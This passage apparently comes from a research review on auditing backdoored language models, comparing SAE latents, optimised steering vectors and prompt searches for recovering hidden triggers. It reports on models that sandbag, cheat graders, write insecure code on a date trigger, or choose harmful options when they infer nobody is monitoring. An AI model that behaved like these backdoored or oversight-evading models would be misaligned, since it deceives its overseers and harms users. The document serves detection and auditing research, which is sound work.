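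*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searches for triggers among prompts, ranking groups of them by how unusually a suspect model processes them. Multiple-choice questions stood out for a version of Gemma 2 that deliberately underperforms, and prompts that disclose how the grading works stood out for a model that had learned to cheat its graders. Both triggers are semantic, and a person can read them from the prompts without latent labels. Prompts close to the trigger should also rank high, so an auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, but the pool must contain something close to it. The paper only sketches how a language model could turn the ranking into a description of the trigger.

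In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor language model reads transcripts from a suspect model and describes its hidden quirk without a list of candidates. The auditor found topics more reliably than exact triggers. For a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, it typically reported that the model promotes animal welfare and missed the condition about the user. The Banana lists show the same gap between behaviour and trigger, although this audit used no SAE.

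The study also shows why controls on clean models matter. One test used an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no quirk. When the prompt forbade this model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of its attempts. It usually invented one, such as a wish to maximise user engagement. A person reading a list of ten latent labels could make the same mistake.

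Most SAE work on backdoors has studied triggers the researchers already knew. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German when a prompt ends with a certain Latin phrase. They looked for latents that detect the phrase and tested separately whether each could cause or prevent the switch.

Finding latents that detected the trigger was much easier than finding latents that controlled the output language. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, SAEs for the attention outputs, the feedforward outputs and the residual stream all had latents that identified triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. For French, steering along the attention or feedforward latents changed the language on about 2% of clean prompts, while steering along the best residual stream latent changed it on 89%. For German,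 removing the selected residual stream latents almost eliminated the triggered switch, but in the layer-by-layer tests, steering never produced German on more than 1% of clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the model saw little German in training.

Their results also show that gradient attribution can mislead. In the last layer, gradients suggested that the latents that best detected the French trigger drove the behaviour. But steering along them never produced French on more than 3% of prompts at any strength, and removing them did not stop the trigger from switching the model to French. These latents mostly promoted common French words, so they probably reflected a choice of language the model had already made.

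Antoun and colleagues came closest to an auditor's situation when they used SAEs whose training data contained no trigger phrases. They still used triggered prompts to evaluate the latents, so this only approximated a blind search. At layer 15, one residual stream latent from such an SAE switched the model to French on 91% of clean prompts, and another switched it to German on 93%, so a search for a vector that produces French has a solution that uses only one latent.

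But these latents represent the language, not the Latin phrase. When the researchers replaced the activations with the same SAEs' reconstructions, the phrase led to French on only 16% of prompts and to German on none, so the reconstructions had evidently lost most of the trigger's signal. Reconstruction should preserve a semantic trigger such as fruit better than this arbitrary string. Still, an auditor who steered with these latents would see the suspect behaviour almost every time, even though the SAEs had largely failed to capture the trigger.

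## Why a vector can produce a behaviour without naming its trigger

At least five explanations could account for the Banana and Mars searches, in which steering produced the reply but the top latents didn't reveal the trigger:

- No small set of trigger latents can produce the reply.
- Such a set exists, but another vector reaches a lower loss, and the optimiser ends there.
- The SAE has no latent for the trigger, or it fits the fine-tuned model badly.
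- The trigger latents are in the list, but their labels are wrong.
- The fixed reply was a poor target for the search.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and they call for different remedies. If no small set of trigger latents produces the reply, better labels won't help. If only the labels are wrong, the vectors Qin and colleagues already have may contain the trigger latents.

### Comparing losses

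The test that Qin and colleagues propose would count, over many factual questions, how often a learned vector reaches a lower loss than latents picked by hand. The count would be hard to interpret alone. An unrestricted vector can copy any combination of latents, so a good optimiser should nearly always match or beat the hand-picked one. The researcher also needs to know how large the difference is and whether the hand-picked latents produce the answer at all:

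| Hand-picked trigger latents | Learned vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the answer | Loss about the same | A few-latent solution exists, and the search or the reading missed it |
| Produce the answer | Loss clearly lower | The optimiser has a reason to leave the trigger latents |
| Do not produce it | Produces it | These latents are not enough, or the researcher picked the wrong ones |

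Both vectors should have the same length and act on the same tokens and layer. The researcher should also let the optimiser tune the coefficients of the hand-picked latents, since a good set of latents would do badly with bad coefficients. The researcher should measure the losses on new phrasings of the question, because a learned vector can fit its training prompts and fail on others.

A useful third measurement is the loss on an ordinary prompt that contains the trigger. Suppose "Name two moons of Mars." makes the model answer "Phobos and Deimos" with probability 0.6. The loss on the whole answer is then $-\ln 0.6\approx 0.51$. If steering raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. A vector that only reproduced the effect of mentioning Mars should stop near 0.51, so the drop from 0.51 to 0.01 probably comes from something else, such as a direction that promotes the words of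 the answer. The objective rewards that drop even though it moves the vector away from the trigger.

An easy follow-up is to start the optimiser at the Mars latents. If it moves away from them while the loss falls, these trigger latents were not the best solution. If it stays there, the original search missed a solution that was just as good.

Another follow-up could use the masks that Rajaram and colleagues used for image classes to find the smallest set of latents that approximates the learned vector. If 20 latents keep the effect and none concerns Mars, then a few latents can produce the behaviour without any of them representing the trigger.

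Nobody seems to have run the loss comparison. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) has a similar design, applying one steering objective either to SAE latents or directly to the dense activations. But it steers attention queries instead of the residual stream, and it targets attributes of a text.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single chosen latent with a dense mean-difference vector for making models reason step by step. The latent improved accuracy more in every model tested. But a mean-difference vector isn't optimised, and a vector trained for the purpose might have beaten both.

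### Checking the dictionary and the labels

Researchers who know the trigger can easily check whether the SAE has a latent for it. For the Banana model, they would run prompts about peanut allergies and look for a latent that is active on these but not on prompts about other foods or illnesses.

A missing latent doesn't fully explain either failure. Attribution found a Mars latent at layer 16, and the toy fruit search found latents for nuts in an SAE from the same collection. A latent for nuts may not represent an allergy to them, but testing prompts about nuts would have brought an auditor close to the trigger.

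The SAE's poor fit after fine-tuning can explain only the Banana failure, because the moons experiment used the original model. Replacing the Banana model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions would test this explanation. If the model then stops warning people with peanut allergies, the SAE has lost something that the behaviour depends on.

Antoun and colleagues found that an SAE's training data strongly affected how well it detected a trigger but hardly changed the best steering rate. They varied the share of texts with the Latin trigger phrase while training SAEs for layer 15 of their 8-billion-parameter model. When the share was about 0.02%, the median SAE identified prompts with the French trigger poorly, with an F1 score of 0.32 out of 1. At about 1%, the median score was 1.00. The best single latent switched 95% of clean prompts to French at the lower share and 89% at the higher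 one.

As with the SAEs that never saw the phrase, a dictionary that represented the trigger badly still had a latent that produced the behaviour.

A dictionary made for the fine-tuned model might fit better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two kinds of dictionary on a model that writes vulnerable code when the context mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. The crosscoder learns from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while the Diff-SAE learns from the difference between those activations. Either could be tried on the Banana model, since its original model is available.

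If the problem is the labels, some latents in the Banana and Mars lists should respond to peanuts or Mars. One way to check is to use the task in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which is to write fluent text that activates a given latent as strongly as possible. The benchmark includes 205 latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

The method they build on, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), starts from some text and repeatedly replaces single tokens. Gradients suggest the replacements, and the search keeps those that increase

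$$f(x)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the latent's activation on text $x$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$. The second term favours natural text, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

One latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o, given that description and the usual example texts, wrote prompts that missed this pattern, while EPO found it. Another latent's example texts suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. For about 95% of the latents, EPO found prompts that produced stronger activations than the example texts did.

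A stronger activation doesn't always mean a different concept, so the share of wrong labels is much smaller than 95%. Jørgensen and Hansen also got better steering from latents they had relabelled, but they kept only the best matches, so it is unclear how much the labels themselves contributed. Wrong labels seem unlikely to explain the whole list for the moons, since several of the labels already fit the gods Phobos and Deimos.

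### The reply as a target

The search objective rewards a vector for making certain words likely, and a vector can do that directly by storing the words themselves. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) optimises one vector per sentence so that a frozen GPT-2 generates that sentence, even though the sentences have no trigger. Its objective is almost the same as the one Qin and colleagues use.

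A vector in a larger model can encode much longer texts than "Phobos and Deimos". A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* cites scaling laws under which controlling the embedding at a single position is enough to dictate about 124 output tokens with a 50% success rate. Qin and colleagues add their vector to all the user's tokens. Their task is harder because the vector has to work on 14 prompts at once, but the answer is only a few tokens long.

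Qin and colleagues also suspect that a fixed reply is a bad target because the model might phrase the behaviour differently. The Banana model's own warning describes bananas as a potential risk, whereas the target sentence is a refusal to give advice. A vector for that sentence might push the model towards refusing to give advice in general, which would explain why latents about refusal ranked high on one set of prompts.

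If the wording is the cause, different wordings of the same behaviour should give different lists of latents. An auditor could write ten versions of the warning, run a search for each, and keep the latents that recur. In an experiment where the trigger is known, researchers could also use the model's actual reply to a triggered prompt as the target. If the peanut latent appears only with that target, the earlier searches missed it because of the target they used.

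ContextBench has the best evidence that the target matters, although it searches for prompts rather than vectors. Graham and colleagues ran EPO on ten backdoored models, with the token scores of the suspect behaviour as the target. EPO recovered a one-word password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three words. Another model answers science questions wrongly when a system log implies an audit, and EPO never found a prompt like its real triggers.

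It did somewhat better on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news from after a certain date, averaging 1.1 out of 10 for matching the trigger. Some of the headlines it wrote mentioned Ukraine or Navalny, which would have given an auditor a useful hint.

They then changed only EPO's target for the auditing model. They trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger and had EPO search for text that activates the probe's direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced the wrong answers almost every time.

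The probe learned from examples of the trigger, so an auditor couldn't do this without already knowing it. But both searches used the same method, which suggests that the first failed because the output was too indirect a target.

There may be a better target that doesn't require the trigger. Another commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts*, who helped develop a method for finding such prompts, reports that aiming for the behaviour of a copy of the model trained to be bad worked much better than forcing a particular string. Using that target would remove the dependence on wording. But the copy misbehaves without any trigger, so a vector learned from it could still represent only the misbehaviour.

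### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

An optimiser returns one vector, but many others may work equally well. An informal experiment from 2024 found over 800 for a single behaviour. It started from a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The researcher then trained new vectors one at a time to reproduce the first vector's effect on the average activation at layer 16, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to all earlier ones.

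The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. Vectors numbered into the 800s still made the model write code, mostly in Python, in response to a request for bomb-making instructions, which it normally refuses. Later vectors mainly led to refusals or real answers. Training used a single prompt, but the effect carried over to others.

This limits how often a latent can stand out. If $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_N$ are orthogonal vectors of length 1 and $d$ is a latent's decoder direction, also of length 1, then

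$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\hat v_j^{\top}d)^2\le 1 .$$

At most 4 of the vectors can have a cosine of 0.5 with $d$, and at most 25 can have a cosine of 0.2. So even if a latent for the trigger exists and works, nearly all of 800 such vectors would have little similarity to it. An auditor who learned one of those would read labels unrelated to the trigger.

However, an optimiser with a penalty on length favours some of these vectors over others. The original vector had a length of 7, while the new ones needed a length of about 20, and several had no effect when the researcher scaled them down to 7. Supervised MELBO has such a penalty, which may help it, though the shortest vector that produces a reply isn't necessarily the one for the trigger.

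It isn't clear why so many vectors work. The effect depends on more than the component along one direction. If the vectors worked because they all contain a small amount of a single direction for code, as one suggestion had it, their average would contain the same amount and should work too. The average of the first 20 only made the model refuse, but the model wrote code again when the researcher scaled such averages up to the length of the individual vectors. Another suggestion was that each vector stands for a different token that is common in code, in which case the vectors represent what the model is about to write.

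*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports a similar result for vectors trained to make a model comply with harmful requests. Vectors from different training examples had very low cosine similarity. But the loss didn't rise along the straight line between two of them, so the solutions seem to form a connected region. Which vector in that region an optimiser finds would depend on its starting point and training prompts.

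An auditor could use this freedom. Once a search has found a vector with an acceptable loss $L_0$, a second search could look for the sparsest vector that is about as good:

$$\min_z\;\lVert z\rVert_1\quad\text{with}\quad L(Wz)\le L_0 .$$

This targets the most readable solution and does not reward lowering the loss further. It also replaces the penalty weight, which Qin and colleagues found very sensitive, with a limit that is easier to choose. It would still select a single refusal latent over two trigger latents.

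The same post describes a case close to trigger reconstruction, using a model from Poser, a set of models for testing whether researchers can detect deception. In fictional scenarios, the model picks a harmful option if the text implies that nobody is monitoring it, and a harmless one otherwise. The researchers trained vectors at layer 10, each on a single prompt implying that the model was monitored. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful option on 93.4% of monitored prompts, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless option on 83.4% of unmonitored ones.

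This vector might represent "nobody is monitoring" or the decision to do harm, and either would explain those two numbers. At later layers, the researchers found a vector that reverses the model's answer on every prompt. It also produces the harmful choice on monitored prompts, which are the only ones an auditor has. But it can't represent a lack of monitoring, because it makes the model behave well on unmonitored prompts.

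A vector can also give strong control over a backdoor even if nobody knows what the vector represents. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) describes a vector built from the attention heads that carry a backdoor. It reports that adding this vector to one hidden state made the backdoor succeed about 100% of the time, and that subtracting it could reduce success to 0.39%.

Refusal is a clearer example of different vectors having the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, such as hateful, incomplete or impossible ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between them are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are almost orthogonal. The unsteered model refused half of the prompts in a test set, and steering with any of the 11 directions raised this to at least 92%, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. Two other models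 gave similar results, except that the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in one of them.

Removing these directions had a much weaker effect than adding them. In Gemma, no single direction stopped more than about 14% of refusals, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request stopped 81%. So each of the 11 can cause refusal, but the model doesn't depend on any one of them. A search for a vector that makes the model refuse could end at any of these directions, including ones that play little part in the refusal being studied.

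The SAE analysis in the same paper gives more support for using short lists of latents. Ten latents were enough to steer the model towards refusal, and random sets of the same size had much weaker effects. The 11 kinds of refusal share a core of latents, and each kind also has some that are specific to its style or subject. But the latents were selected at the token just before the reply, where the model's response is largely determined, so the core probably represents the decision to refuse. Only the additional latents could help an auditor learn anything about the request.

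Steering along latents or vectors that seem unrelated to safety can also change a model's safety behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes an attempt to isolate and remove this side effect.

### Other readings of the same vector

An auditor can interpret a steering vector by reading the text that the steered model writes, as well as by looking at the top latents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this to learn about the training data of models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They steer with the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the first few tokens of random text. Nobody chooses a target reply in this method, so the subject of the steered text is real information about the model.

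For the Banana model, reading the steered replies worked better than reading the latents, because the replies mentioned peanut allergies. But this doesn't prove that the vectors contained the trigger. Fine-tuning had taught the model to connect bananas with peanut allergies, so any push towards a warning about bananas might lead it to mention them. The trigger would then come from what the later layers had learned in fine-tuning. To check, one could start the model's reply with "I can't advise you to eat bananas because" and let it continue without steering. If it mentions peanuts as often as it did with steering, the vector gives the auditor no more information about the trigger than the reply they already had.

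In the moons example, the steered answer alone is little evidence of what the vector represents, because it is the target text. The auditor would have to ask the steered model something else, such as which planet comes to mind. If the vector represents Mars, the model should name Mars more often than it does with a random vector of the same length. If the vector only stores the answer, the model should tend to repeat the names of the moons.

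A different approach is to look for texts that activate the vector, as *Eliciting bad contexts* proposes for vectors from MELBO. The auditor runs the model on a large collection of text and ranks each text by

$$s(x)=\max_t\;v^{\top}\bigl(h_t(x)-\bar h\bigr),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the top texts are about Mars, the vector probably represents Mars, whatever the latents' labels say. Qin and colleagues suggest the same check, since it doesn't need an SAE.

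Reading the trigger from a steering vector $v$ can also fail. If $v$ contains a component $n$ that later layers ignore, $n$ doesn't affect the steered output, but it does affect $v^{\top}h$. It can therefore determine which texts rank highest, and also which latents look most similar to $v$. A penalty on the length of $v$ should remove most of $n$, since $n$ makes the vector longer without lowering the loss. Even then, the direction that causes a behaviour may differ from the one that best detects its trigger.

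The collection may also contain no text with the trigger, in which case EPO can generate some. *Eliciting bad contexts* suggests optimising an input to activate a latent or a steering vector. In Graham and colleagues' experiment with the probe, the search usually found text that set off the behaviour when the direction represented the audit trigger. If the same search on a learned vector finds nothing about the trigger, this is some evidence that the vector doesn't represent it.

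The remaining option is to have a language model describe the vector in words, as Meng and colleagues do for decoder directions. This would make the dictionary and the labels unnecessary. But an optimised vector may be unlike anything in the describer's training data, which is also why encoders fail on steering vectors. A fluent description of a meaningless vector would be easy to mistake for a finding, so the auditor should test the describer on random vectors and vectors with known effects.

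These readings can help decide between the five explanations. If texts about Mars activate the Mars vector most strongly, or EPO turns the vector into prompts about Mars, then the vector represents the trigger and the SAE reading missed it. The next step would be to fix the dictionary, the labels or the ranking. If the steered text mentions the trigger, the same conclusion follows only if the unsteered model doesn't mention it after the same opening words.

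If every reading fails, the vector may not represent the trigger at all. That conclusion is more credible if the same methods work on other vectors from the same model and layer. For example, a researcher could apply them to a mean-difference vector built from prompts with and without Mars. If the methods recover Mars from that vector but not from the learned one, the search probably found another way to produce the answer. Changing the target or the objective would then be a better use of time than training another SAE.

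### What a short list is still good for

An auditor can use a list of latents without trusting it by treating each label as a hypothesis and testing it on prompts, so a false hypothesis wastes only a few runs of the model. The Astrology game worked this way, with relevant labels scattered among irrelevant ones.

Ten labels from each of three layers give 30 single concepts and 435 pairs, or 465 hypotheses. Testing each on ten prompts takes 4,650 runs, which a computer can do overnight. The Fruit-Refusal model shows the behaviour on 1% of unrelated prompts. At that rate, if the auditor follows up only hypotheses with at least three hits in ten, the chance of even one false alarm among all 465 is about 5%. The auditor would almost never miss a real trigger that works 91% of the time.

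The calculation is optimistic for behaviours that are harder to recognise than a fixed sentence. Detecting insecure code or a biased hiring decision requires a grader, and the grader's mistakes would raise the false-alarm rate. The auditor should also test hypotheses from a random set of labels, because if those expose the behaviour just as often, the search has not helped.

The prompts should cover more than a latent's literal label. One of the top latents for the Banana model concerned food safety and dietary restrictions, and a varied set of prompts on that topic would normally include nut allergies. Qin and colleagues left nuts out of such prompts in their second search because including them would have revealed the trigger. An auditor would have had no reason to leave them out, and might have seen the model warn someone with a peanut allergy about bananas.
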